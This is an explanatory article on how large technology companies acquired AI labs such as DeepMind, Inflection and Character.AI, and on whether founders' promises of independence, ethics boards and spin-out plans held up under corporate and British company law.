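# Acquisitions of AI labs and whether promised independence survives

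## How a lab changes owner and what a buyer can promise

An artificial intelligence (AI) lab is a company or research group that develops AI models, usually at great expense and often before it has much to sell. Larger technology companies have taken over several of the best-known labs through acquisitions or licence-and-hire deals. In an acquisition, the larger company buys the lab's shares or business and gains legal control of it. In a licence-and-hire deal, it pays to use a start-up's technology and hires the leaders and much of the staff, without buying the company. Founders who worry about how others might use powerful AI have sometimes asked for an independence promise, which is any commitment by the buyer to limit its own control over the lab after the deal. These promises have covered safety oversight, forbidden uses and self-government. They are meant to protect the lab's safety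 mission, which is its stated aim of developing AI safely and for public benefit, including any limits on use that follow from that aim.

Most of the evidence on whether buyers keep such promises comes from three deals. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Google bought the company in January 2014.

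Suleyman founded Inflection AI in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman to create a "personal AI for everyone", which became a chatbot named Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team and licensed Inflection's technology. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's merger regulator, examined the transaction in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

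Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021 to offer chatbots that play characters the user chooses. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's technology and hired Shazeer and several colleagues. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) puts the deal at $2.7 billion.

### Why labs sell, and why founders want protection

Hassabis says he sold DeepMind to Google to get computing power. In an interview with Fortune, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said he had known that DeepMind was in some ways underselling itself, but had cared more about getting to AGI sooner, which Google's computers would allow. He had turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta). Hassabis still runs AI for Google and was speaking twelve years after the sale, so his account probably flatters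 the choice a little. But the need for computing power was real and has grown since. Hassabis says even Google later found that it didn't have enough for two frontier projects at once.

A lab without a rich parent has to keep raising money to pay for computing power. Drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Axios reported in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that the sale gave DeepMind a parent with a large and steady income, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for funds.

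A lab also has to keep its staff. The CMA lists expertise, along with computing power and data, as a key input to AI models, and it found developers competing for skilled people with very large pay packages. Because the technology dates so quickly, a lab that loses its researchers may soon have little left worth selling. Inflection faced these pressures together. Its chatbot, Pi, performed broadly as well as many rivals but had a very small share of British visits to such services, and the CMA thought the business would have struggled to win customers from its competitors. Joining Microsoft let the team continue working on consumer AI with Microsoft's funding.

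The same dependence explains why a founder might want written commitments from the buyer. A lab that sells itself to get computers will have to ask its owner for more every year, and the owner will have views about how they should be used. If the founders also expect to build AGI, they are handing over the decision about who may use it and how. They have the most bargaining power just before they sign. A founder who accepts less than the highest bid may be able to ask for other terms in exchange, though how much the buyer gives up depends on what control it acquires.

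### What passes to the buyer in a share purchase

A buyer can purchase a company's assets or its shares. In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses the equipment, patents and contracts it wants, some of which must be transferred separately. In a share purchase, it pays the existing shareholders for their shares, and the company remains the same legal person under a new owner. The buyer then controls the entire business without separate transfers, as TELFA (2025), a network of European law firms, explains. It also takes on the company's debts and disputes, acquiring it "warts and all", as LexisNexis' *Share purchases*, a guide for lawyers, puts it. This section follows British company law because DeepMind was a British company. American law differs in detail, but a majority shareholder ordinarily chooses the board there too.

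Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a company is a subsidiary of another if that other company holds a majority of its voting rights, is a member (in practice, a shareholder) with the right to appoint or remove most of its directors, or is a member that controls most of its votes through an agreement with other members. The subsidiary is wholly owned if its only members are the parent and the parent's own subsidiaries or nominees, which means nobody else has a vote.

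A buyer with a majority of the votes also controls who sits on the board. Under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director before the end of the director's term by ordinary resolution, which requires more than half the votes, whatever the company has agreed with that director. So a parent company can remove a founder from the board even if the founder's service contract guarantees a seat. The founder has a right to speak at the meeting and may have a claim for compensation.

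Owning a lab also gives the parent control of its budget. Under Britain's standard company rules, which Company Law Club reproduces in *Model articles*, the directors run the business day to day, and the parent has chosen the directors. Shareholders can also instruct the directors to do or not do a particular thing by special resolution, which takes 75% of the votes, and a sole owner always has enough. In practice a parent rarely needs to pass formal resolutions about spending, since it can decline to provide more money or chips.

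In a share sale, patents, code and trained models stay with the company that already owned them, as the legal-services firm Sprintlaw notes in *Share Sale vs Asset Sale*. The buyer controls them through its shares, and the directors it appoints can later license them to the parent or transfer them outright. That later step is what matters to a founder with a safety mission, because a promise attached to the lab does little good once another company in the group has the models.

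A share takeover also leaves employment contracts unchanged, because the same company goes on employing the same people. For that reason, it falls outside the British regulations that protect workers when a business passes to a new employer. The government guide *Employment Rights on the Transfer of an Undertaking* (2014), published in the month that Google bought DeepMind, explains this. Staff can still resign, and if a lab's researchers have other offers, this puts pressure on the parent even when no agreement mentions it.

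### What moves in a licence-and-hire deal

Hutchinson calls these deals "pracquisitions", since each is practically an acquisition. Others call them reverse acquihires. In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer wants the engineers but buys the whole company to get them, and every shareholder receives part of the price. In the reverse version, the large company hires the people directly and licenses the technology. It usually takes no shares or only a minority stake. The start-up keeps its name, legal existence and board.

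Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection had five parts, according to the CMA:

- offers of employment to Inflection's staff, including Suleyman and Simonyan;
- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to license it to others too;
- a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring;
- a larger line of credit for Inflection, with fewer restrictions on how it could spend the money;
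- a support agreement, under which some of the staff who had left would help Inflection through a transition.

Hutchinson gives the price as about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. She argues that the licence fee mainly protects the start-up's founders and directors, whom investors could accuse of breaching their duties to the company when its best engineers leave. The large payment gives investors something and lets the board describe the whole arrangement as a commercial deal. She adds that a non-exclusive licence also sounds reassuring to regulators, although the technology is worth much less to anyone who does not have the engineers.

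Deals of this kind also appeal to buyers because they are fast. The United States requires companies to report large acquisitions under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and to wait before completing them. These deals generally need no such filing because they typically transfer no voting shares or assets, according to *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, a panel summary by Cornerstone Research. In March 2026 the top antitrust official at the US Federal Trade Commission said the deals appeared to have no purpose except avoiding the reporting rules, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*. British law gives more weight to what a deal does than to its form. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had in effect acquired Inflection's capacity to develop models and chatbots, and that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as a merger even if nothing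 else changed hands. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition.

The legal form of the deal matters a great deal for a promise of independence. After a share purchase, the lab still exists as a company with its people and models inside it, and a promise can attach to that company. After a licence-and-hire deal, the start-up is formally more independent than any subsidiary, since its charter is intact and the large company may not own any of its shares. But the people who were supposed to carry out the safety mission now work for the large company, under its contracts and policies, and the start-up's charter does not bind it. The Federation of American Scientists describes the company that remains as often hollowed out. Any promise meant to follow the work has to go into the licence, as a limit on what the large company may do with the models, or into the agreements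 with the people it hires. Without more drafting, a limit in the licence would cover the old models but not the new ones that the same team goes on to build.

### The forms a promise can take

Independence promises range from a sentence in an interview to an order that a public authority can enforce. In rough order of strength, from the weakest:

1. A public statement is a declaration by the buyer or its executives that the lab will keep some freedom or that the buyer will respect some limit. The buyer can withdraw it by making another statement, at some cost to its reputation.
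2. An internal policy is a rule that the buyer sets for its own conduct, such as a list of uses it will refuse. Employees can appeal to it, but the management that adopted it can rewrite it.
3. A contract term is a clause that binds the buyer to another party, who can in principle go to court over a breach. DeepMind and Google reportedly signed such a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, before the sale; 9to5Google, summarising a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, described an arrangement to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own.
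4. An oversight board with defined powers is a group of people with written authority to inspect the lab's work, or to approve or block certain decisions. Without the written authority it is an advisory committee, and the buyer may thank it and carry on.
5. A company charter (in Britain, the articles of association) contains the company's own constitutional rules, which can state a purpose or reserve decisions to particular directors. It continues to bind the company when the directors change.
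6. A condition held by a regulator is an undertaking that the buyer gives to a public authority in return for permission to complete the deal. The authority can enforce it, and the buyer cannot release itself.

The order is only rough, because a form that looks strong can depend on people the buyer controls. A contract with the lab itself has this problem, because after the sale the buyer appoints the directors who would have to decide to sue. An oversight board has it too if the buyer picks the members or can amend the policy that gives the board its powers.

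A charter protects a lab against its buyer only if somebody independent of the buyer remains a member or has some other right to object. British law lets a company entrench a rule in its articles, so that changing it takes more than the usual 75% vote. But the members can still change an entrenched rule if they all agree, so no company can make a provision permanently unchangeable, as the accountancy body ACCA points out. Unanimous agreement is hard to get in a company with hundreds of shareholders. But a wholly owned subsidiary has one shareholder, or a few that all answer to the parent, so the parent can change even the most heavily entrenched clause whenever it wants.

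A regulator's condition avoids this problem because the buyer does not own the regulator. But competition authorities judge deals by their effect on competition, and a lab's safety mission is not ordinarily part of the test. Authorities also differ in how willing they are to accept promises about future behaviour. *Game over*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes on Microsoft's attempt to buy the games publisher Activision, contrasted the CMA's strict approach with the European Commission's more flexible one. Licence-and-hire deals add a practical difficulty, because a regulator can order a company to sell a factory, but the CMA has limited power to make individuals change employers, as the law firm Linklaters points out in *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*.

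### Five questions for each deal

Because the label on a promise is a poor guide to its strength, it helps to put the same questions to every deal:

1. What did the buyer promise?
2. Where did the parties write it down?
3. Who could enforce it?
4. Who could change it?
5. What happened?

The third and fourth questions matter most, and they can have different answers. For example, the founders might be able to enforce a contract that the buyer and the lab could agree to amend without them. Enforcement also depends on legal standing (the right to bring a particular claim to court), which people who care about a promise do not automatically have. The fifth question needs some care because a promise can stop mattering without anyone breaking it, for instance when the parent moves the work to a team that the promise never covered. Where the text is secret, as with DeepMind's Review Agreement, the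 answer to the first question depends on what people who had seen or heard about it chose to tell reporters.

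## The terms of Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014

Hassabis told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when the largest technology companies began competing for AI researchers, Metz, Weise and colleagues reported in the New York Times (*Ego, fear and money*, 2023). The protection he had expected from independence then had to come from the terms that he and his co-founders asked of Google.

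### How the founders got their terms

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a neural network that recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. They then put themselves up for auction, and the contest alarmed Hassabis. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind took part, but DeepMind dropped out early. Google won at $44 million because the three wanted to work there and stopped the auction while the bids were still rising.

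DeepMind couldn't compete at those prices. Its first major investors, Peter Thiel and his venture capital firm, had put in £1.4 million. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, had added $5 million after Hassabis warned him that superintelligent machines might threaten humanity. Musk wanted to monitor the company's work, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023). Within weeks of talking to Hassabis, he had also described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, then Google's chief executive.

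Page wanted to buy DeepMind after seeing a demonstration of its software playing Atari games, which it had taught itself to play. Three people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company by the end of 2012. Page approached DeepMind in 2013. He led the deal himself, according to the technology site Re/code, as quoted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014).

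The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg offered more money than Google but would not accept these conditions. Google agreed to them. The founders therefore probably gave up some money for their safeguards, but less than the full gap between the two offers, since Hassabis also wanted Google's computers.

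DeepMind's bargaining position was weaker than it looked to Google. Suleyman has admitted that he bluffed about the company's backing from investors. The bluff mattered because a start-up without generous investors can't keep turning down buyers who refuse its terms.

When Musk, an investor in DeepMind, heard at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy the company, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to stop the sale by raising money for an alternative. According to Isaacson, the two men shut themselves in a closet during a party in Los Angeles and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis, and Musk tried to persuade him that Page was the wrong person to control AI's future. They failed to raise the money, and the sale went ahead.

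Google was mostly buying people. Kopytoff (2014) noted in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, a few days after the sale, that DeepMind had around 50 employees and no commercial product. Google calculated what to pay as a price per engineer. If Google paid the $650 million that Metz and colleagues give as its offer, the price was about $13 million per employee. It had paid nearly $15 million per person for Hinton and his students. The comparison is crude, since not everyone at DeepMind was an engineer, but it shows where the founders' leverage came from. They could not outspend a determined buyer, but they could make the purchase nearly worthless by leaving and taking the researchers with them.

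### Why the reported price varies

Reports of the price range from about $400 million to $650 million, and most of the difference probably comes from confusing dollars with pounds. Google confirmed the purchase but declined to disclose the price. Business Insider's *Google To Buy Artificial Intelligence Company DeepMind* pointed out that Re/code reported $400 million without giving a source. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* put the price at £400 million.

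At the exchange rate of the time, $400 million and £400 million were very different prices. Silicon UK converted Re/code's $400 million into £242 million, which implies about $1.65 to the pound. At that rate, £400 million was about $660 million, close to the $650 million offer reported in the New York Times. It also fits the figure of more than $600 million in 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which drew on a profile of Hassabis that MIT Technology Review published later in 2014. Kopytoff gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, apparently from the early dollar reports.

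Most likely, Google paid about £400 million and someone mistakenly reported the number in dollars. Fortune (2019) gave the price as £400 million but converted it to $486 million, because the pound had fallen a long way by then. A reader who sees only the dollar figures could easily think there were three different prices.

### What Google agreed to

Neither company has published the sale contract, so the terms come from reporters and from people who took part. There are four of them:

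- **A base in London.** City A.M. reported at the time of the sale that DeepMind would remain there.
- **A ban on military use.** Metz and colleagues describe this as one of the founders' two conditions. Other accounts of the deal extend the ban to surveillance.
- **An ethics board.** The board was to review safety and ethics and to include people from outside the company.
- **The Review Agreement.** This contract reportedly put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of the ethics board.

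The London base is the easiest term to confirm, since Google kept to it publicly. It gave the founders some distance from California and spared the staff a move, but the lab remained in Google's chain of command, so its priorities could still be set from abroad. City A.M. also reported that DeepMind would answer to Jeff Dean, a senior engineer in Google's systems and infrastructure group, with Alan Eustace, a senior vice president, in overall charge.

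The scope of the ban on military use is harder to determine. Whether it includes surveillance matters in practice, because a ban on military use alone would not stop a company from selling a tracking system to a police force. The reported condition also covers "DeepMind's technology", which had a clear meaning in 2014, when the lab had its own small team and code. The meaning became less clear as Google built the lab's methods into its own products.

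Accounts differ on how independent of Google the ethics board would be. Metz and colleagues call it independent. Isaacson writes that Page "initially agreed" to create a safety council with Musk as a member, which suggests that Page could grant the board and perhaps withdraw it. 9to5Google reported that Hassabis was setting up the board inside Google. These descriptions could all be partly right, since a board may have outside members and still depend on the company for information, meetings and its existence. But a board that Hassabis assembled inside Google would be much easier to ignore than one whose members had rights of their own.

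### The Review Agreement

The Review Agreement was the most ambitious of the four terms and has the least evidence behind it. Hal Hodson described it in the magazine *1843* in 2019. According to 9to5Google's summary, his source was a person familiar with the transaction, who said that DeepMind and Google had signed the contract in the year before the acquisition. Under it, the ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, whenever that happened. The source said the agreement was more than cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and most dangerous technology.

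One unnamed person is the only source for the contract's name, its date, its clause about AGI and the claim that a court would uphold it. That person may well have been right, since people who work on a large acquisition read its contracts. But someone close to DeepMind would also have had reason to describe the protection as strong, and outsiders can't check without the contract's text.

Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, has said that the structure reduced Google's control over an asset it was paying heavily for. A buyer's negotiator has no obvious reason to exaggerate what he conceded, so Google probably did give up some control, and the founders' protections were probably more than an informal understanding. His statement does not confirm the specific clause giving the ethics board control of AGI.

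There is also some doubt about who would have controlled AGI. Futurism, reporting on the same article by Hodson, wrote that the safeguards could leave Hassabis and his team in control of it. That differs from giving control to a board with outside members, unless the founders made up much of the board. 9to5Google mentions a rumour that all three founders were on the board. If the rumour is true, the agreement protected the founders' control of AGI at least as much as it protected the public from misuse. The founders may have seen little difference between the two, since they believed that their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build AGI, but someone outside the company might want more assurance than that.

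Suppose that the contract was exactly as Hodson's source described it. It would still have been hard to use, for several reasons:

1. Somebody would have to decide that a system was AGI. Researchers have no agreed test for this, and Google would have had a very expensive reason to answer "not yet".
2. Until then the board's reported power over AGI would not apply. Google could go on using everything short of AGI, including the models and methods from which AGI would presumably come.
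3. Control of AGI is of limited use without the means to run it. The computers would belong to Google, and so would the budget.
4. If DeepMind and Google were the only parties to the contract, Google could arrange to amend it once it owned DeepMind.

A fairly simple solution to the last problem would be to make the founders or the outside board members parties to the contract, so that the companies could not change it without them. It is not public whether DeepMind's lawyers did this. Google's reorganisation in 2015 raised a similar difficulty, because it placed DeepMind under a new parent company, Alphabet. A contract ordinarily binds only those who sign it, and Alphabet did not exist when the parties reportedly signed this one. The agreement may still have applied to Alphabet, as 9to5Google presumed.

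Google may have agreed to the clause because it seemed like a small concession in 2014. Google would get the researchers and their work immediately, and in return it would give up control of a machine that nobody knew how to build. Even five years later, some of Hodson's anonymous sources doubted that DeepMind would ever achieve AGI, according to Futurism. Harrison's remark suggests that at least one person at Google took the concession seriously. But a promise about a distant event is much easier to make than one that takes effect next quarter, partly because the people who sign it may expect to have retired by then.

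From 2015 to 2021, DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for a more independent legal structure. These negotiations are perhaps the best evidence of how much the founders trusted the arrangement. They would have had less reason to negotiate if they had been sure they already held an enforceable right to the most important thing their company might ever make.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board held its first meeting on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale. Three people familiar with the meeting told Metz and colleagues that the members gathered in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson writes that Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, Reid Hoffman and a few others attended, and that it was the board's only meeting.

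This was an odd group to act as a check on Google. Page and Schmidt led the company, and Hassabis ran the lab under review and worked for Page. Musk had been an investor in DeepMind until Google bought him out, and he had tried to prevent the purchase. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, came closest to being a disinterested outsider. The founders had asked for a board of technologists and ethicists, but none of the people Isaacson names was an ethicist.

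Page and Musk also disagreed about the danger the board had met to discuss. At Musk's birthday party in California's Napa Valley, Page had argued that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines and that different kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best one winning. Musk replied that this would doom humanity, and Page accused him of favouring his own species. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel about a month before the board met; Isaacson puts it in 2013. On either date, Page, who ran Google, had already told Musk, the board's best-known outside member, that he didn't share Musk's central fear. Page could still have respected the board's decisions, but he was unlikely to think the board was necessary.

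Musk came away thinking that the council was "basically bullsh-t", according to Isaacson. Isaacson writes that this disappointment pushed Musk to hold his own dinners about AI safety, to raise the subject with President Obama in May 2015, and then to found OpenAI with Sam Altman, who was running a programme for start-ups at the time. But if the council met in August, its failure cannot have led to the conversation with Obama in May.

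The meeting at SpaceX cannot have given Musk the idea of a rival lab. Seven weeks earlier, on 24 June 2015, he had replied "Agree on all" to an email in which Altman set out a plan for a new AI lab. By 20 November, Altman was planning to put Musk on the new lab's board of directors, and OpenAI was founded before the end of the year. Musk hosted the people who had to oversee DeepMind while he was helping to plan its competitor. His low opinion of DeepMind's oversight board may have been fair, but he was not a neutral judge of whether Google's lab was in safe hands.

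Musk's involvement with OpenAI ended his role as an overseer. A board member would need to see unpublished research to judge whether DeepMind was close to AGI, and Google could not sensibly show it to someone recruiting researchers for a rival. Hoffman later joined OpenAI's board too. DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders who understood AGI and took it seriously. There were few such people in 2015, and several of them wanted to build it themselves. A conflict-of-interest rule would have dealt with Musk's departure if someone had also been responsible for replacing him and calling the next meeting.

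Google could have found other members. If Isaacson is right that the board never met again, Google either did not try or did not succeed. Musk could not insist, because he had lost his shares in the sale, and with them any say in how DeepMind was run. The founders might have had a claim under the Review Agreement, but only if they were parties to it and were willing to take their employer to court. Even then, the case would have been awkward to bring, because the AGI that the board was supposed to control did not yet exist.

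### A secret board and a public one

Outsiders knew almost nothing of this at the time. Suleyman repeatedly declined to tell academics and journalists who sat on the board, although he had said he wanted to make the names public (Nature World News, 2016). In October 2017, Gizmodo quoted the Guardian as saying it had been unable to establish who the members were, what they discussed or whether they had ever officially met. The only documented meeting had taken place more than two years earlier.

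Google could have published the board's membership and powers without revealing any research. Some secrecy would have been reasonable, since a board that reviews unpublished research can't meet in public, and members might speak more freely if reporters don't know their names. But keeping the membership and powers secret prevented public pressure, the only pressure that might have worked without a lawsuit. Outsiders couldn't ask a member why the board had stopped meeting, or embarrass Google over a vacant seat, because they didn't know who the members were.

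In October 2017 DeepMind launched another group, DeepMind Ethics & Society, with much publicity. It had eight full-time researchers and six outside fellows, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Diane Coyle. DeepMind planned to expand it to 25 full-time employees within a year and publish all of its research. The group would study subjects such as algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported no sign that it would examine DeepMind's own work. Gizmodo described its role as advising the company's scientists.

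The secret ethics board still existed on paper. Suleyman said in 2017 that it concentrated on questions about AGI, which Quartz described as a problem with an outlook of 10 to 30 years. This fits Hodson's later account of the Review Agreement. The board reportedly had great authority, but only over AGI, which did not yet exist. Its inactivity was therefore easy to excuse, since it had no particular reason to meet in any given year, and nobody on it was responsible for what the lab was releasing in the meantime. DeepMind had by then got into trouble over its use of British patients' records, which had nothing to do with AGI. The company also had a public group with named members, but that group had no authority over it.

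Google does not appear to have said whether the Review Agreement is still in force. Hodson's 2019 article treated it as a live contract, but DeepMind has since become part of a much larger organisation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a Responsibility and Safety Council that works across its teams, monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. The company presents the council as part of its internal governance, separate from its work with independent outside experts. The council can do useful work, and it probably has more to do than the ethics board ever did, since it reviews the systems the company is building now. But a company can overrule its own council, and the founders had asked in 2013 for people whom Google could not overrule.

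## DeepMind's negotiations for independence, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's founders spent about six years trying to win back some of the control they had sold. They saw an opportunity in 2015, when Google reorganised under a new parent, Alphabet. Google became Alphabet's largest company, and more speculative ventures could become separate companies alongside it. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of them, as Dastin reported in *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"* (2025), citing three people familiar with the effort.

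Alphabet already reported DeepMind's results separately from Google's, under "Other Bets", its heading for ventures outside Google, and did so until early 2023, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). But this only helped investors see where the losses were. The founders wanted a legal structure that would keep Google from simply overruling the lab.

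The most detailed account of DeepMind's proposals is *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Axios, summarising the book, reported that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to push Google into letting DeepMind go. As a biography, the book presents the talks mostly from Hassabis's side, and Google has said little about them publicly.

### A board of nine

By summer 2016, according to Mallaby, there was a term sheet for a semi-independent company within Alphabet. Its board would have three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent directors.

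A majority on the nine-member board would have been five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have carried a decision without two of the independent directors. The independents would therefore have settled any serious dispute. This would have been a much stronger check than the ethics board, whose reported authority over AGI began only once DeepMind had built it. The directors would have had authority before then, because a company's board approves budgets, appoints the chief executive and meets several times a year.

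The weak point was that Alphabet could remove any director, including the independents, by ordinary resolution if it kept a majority of the shareholder votes. But British company law allowed some protection against this. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld a company's articles that tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove him. DeepMind's founders could have asked for a special share with the same effect. They would also have needed a say in choosing the independents, and a budget that Alphabet couldn't cut the year after an unwelcome vote. Without those protections, the nine-seat board would have left Alphabet in control, though DeepMind might have voiced more disagreement.

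The decision belonged to Larry Page, who was Alphabet's chief executive and, with his co-founder Sergey Brin, held a majority of its votes. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Page as a sympathiser and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. But Page and Brin were largely absent from these negotiations. That left Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who regarded AI as central to Google's search engine and its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. Page and Brin could have overruled Pichai, and he had no obvious legal veto over how Alphabet arranged its subsidiaries. But a separate DeepMind would have needed a contract with Google for its computers and for the sale of its work.

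Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, also opposed a spin-out. Dastin reports that she and other executives thought AI was too strategic to let go. They also contrasted DeepMind, whose only customer was Google, with Waymo, the self-driving car business that soon became a separate Alphabet company and could expect many customers. This was a fair commercial objection. A company with one customer isn't very independent in practice, however its board is set up, because the customer can ruin it by buying less.

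According to Dastin's sources, the executives told Hassabis that a spin-out was out of the question. That is hard to reconcile with the further term sheets Mallaby describes. Alphabet's leaders may have disagreed with one another, or some may have found it easier to keep talking than to refuse. Google lost little by talking, since DeepMind's researchers kept working for it throughout.

### The plan to walk out

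The founders also prepared to leave without Google's consent. Mallaby writes that they collected $5 billion in pledges, including $1 billion from Reid Hoffman, who had attended the ethics board's 2015 meeting. The money would fund a new lab, set up as a company limited by guarantee.

Many British charities and membership bodies use this form. The company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. The members normally elect the directors. Since there are no shares, nobody can buy a controlling stake, and there are no dividends. This had an obvious appeal for founders who had already sold one company to a much larger one. But Hoffman and the other backers would have been donors, or at best lenders, with no shares to sell if the lab built something enormously valuable.

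The choice of members also matters. If Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg were the only members, the legal form would have protected the lab from Google and from its donors but left the founders answerable mainly to each other. A wider membership would have been a better check on the founders, though it might also have voted them out.

DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, Hodson reports, after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. Without that income, it would have needed roughly £336 million a year, or about $430 million at that year's exchange rate, and the $5 billion in pledges would have lasted more than eleven years. But its spending rose. In the five years to 2024, according to Dastin, DeepMind spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses, and at that rate $5 billion would last a little over two and a half years. The pledges would have given the founders time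 to find more money, probably from another large technology company.

A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, posted on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful about the general problem. It discusses the attempt to finance DeepMind independently before the 2014 sale, and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic show it was possible, though hard, for an independent lab to raise enough money. That is true, but both labs later raised much of their money from large technology companies by selling stakes, which a company limited by guarantee can't do.

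### Whether the law would have let them go

The founders' advisers debated whether a walk-out could succeed in law. Google's position was strong on paper:

- **The shares.** Google was DeepMind's sole shareholder. The founders could resign from the company, but they couldn't take it with them.
- **The intellectual property.** Under British law, an employer normally owns the code that employees write and the inventions they make as part of their jobs. The new lab would have had to start again from published papers and whatever its researchers knew.
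- **The employment contracts.** English courts will enforce a clause that stops people from joining a competitor or recruiting old colleagues for a time after they leave, if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Californian courts generally won't enforce a ban on joining a competitor, but DeepMind's main office was in London.

The Review Agreement would not have helped much with the second of these. It reportedly limited Google's control of the intellectual property, which might have stopped Google from moving the code out of DeepMind. But it gave Hassabis no right to take the code with him, because the code belonged to the company he would be leaving.

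Planning the departure was legally risky. Company directors must avoid conflicts of interest, so a founder on DeepMind's board who recruited its staff for a competing lab would have been in serious trouble. Courts can also order a departing team to stop recruiting, or to stay out of a competing business for a while, if its members gained a head start by breaking their duties. The donors had reason to be careful too, since anyone who knowingly persuades employees to break their contracts can be liable for the damage. When Microsoft hired Inflection's team in 2024, it paid for a waiver of claims over the hiring, but Google would have had no reason to sell Hoffman a similar waiver.

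But British courts can't order an employee to work. Google could have sued, demanded its code back and kept some people idle for perhaps a year, but it would still have lost them. So a walk-out could plausibly have succeeded as a mass resignation if the founders were patient and planned the order of their steps carefully. It could not have immediately produced an independent DeepMind with its models and its name.

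That made the threat useful mainly for bargaining. Hodson thought that the researchers' loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, DeepMind's only shareholder, because Google would rather have them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's favourable publicity helped too. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and losing the people responsible would have been both embarrassing and expensive for Google.

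But the threat was weaker than at the time of the sale. Google would still have had Google Brain, its strong AI research group in the United States. The founders and early employees also had payments from the sale that depended on their staying, and a source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the founders' payment dates back by two years. Hodson put the value of Hassabis's stock at around £100 million. He thought Hassabis cared about money only as a means to his work, but the few hundred people Hassabis needed to bring with him had mortgages, and a nonprofit could not have given them Google shares.

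Some researchers left DeepMind on their own. Dastin reports that several people at OpenAI had worked at DeepMind, and that some of those who left thought OpenAI, then a nonprofit, was a safer place to develop AI than a company owned by Alphabet. DeepMind's founders made the same argument. Leaving was legally much simpler than negotiating independence for the whole lab, but it did nothing to make DeepMind more independent.

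### The global interest company

Pichai responded with a plan to divide the lab. DeepMind's applied teams, which turned research into products, would move into Google. The research side would leave and become what the founders called a "global interest company".

For Pichai this was a sensible trade. Google would keep the part of DeepMind that was useful to search and cloud in the next few years, and the founders would get the part that might build AGI. But the two parts weren't really separate. If AI was central to Google's business, so was the research that would produce the next generation of AI, and Google would want a right to use that too.

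The founders presented the plan to staff in 2017 at a meeting in Aviemore, in the Scottish Highlands. Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy*, dates the meeting to May and describes more than three hundred employees in a hotel and conference complex that DeepMind had rented. Hassabis and Suleyman told them that DeepMind would become a nonprofit, partly owned by Google, and would work for humanity like the United Nations or the Gates Foundation. It would give Google an exclusive licence to its technology. They expected to complete the separation by September.

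People who were there told Olson that the staff loved the idea, which would let them keep the pay and comforts of a technology company while working on the world's largest problems. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that they were loyal to the founders, but it is weak evidence that they would have joined a walk-out, since they would have had to give up those comforts to pursue the mission.

No country's law provides for a "global interest company". The founders would have had to build one from existing legal forms, and the description they gave in Scotland mixed at least two. A company limited by guarantee has no shares, so Google couldn't have owned part of it in the usual sense. Google could have been a member with some of the votes, or owned shares in a trading company underneath the nonprofit. These arrangements would have given it different amounts of power. The name resembles that of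 Britain's community interest company, which has a legal lock on its assets and a public regulator. A similar lock would have given somebody other than Google and the founders a reason to watch what happened to the technology.

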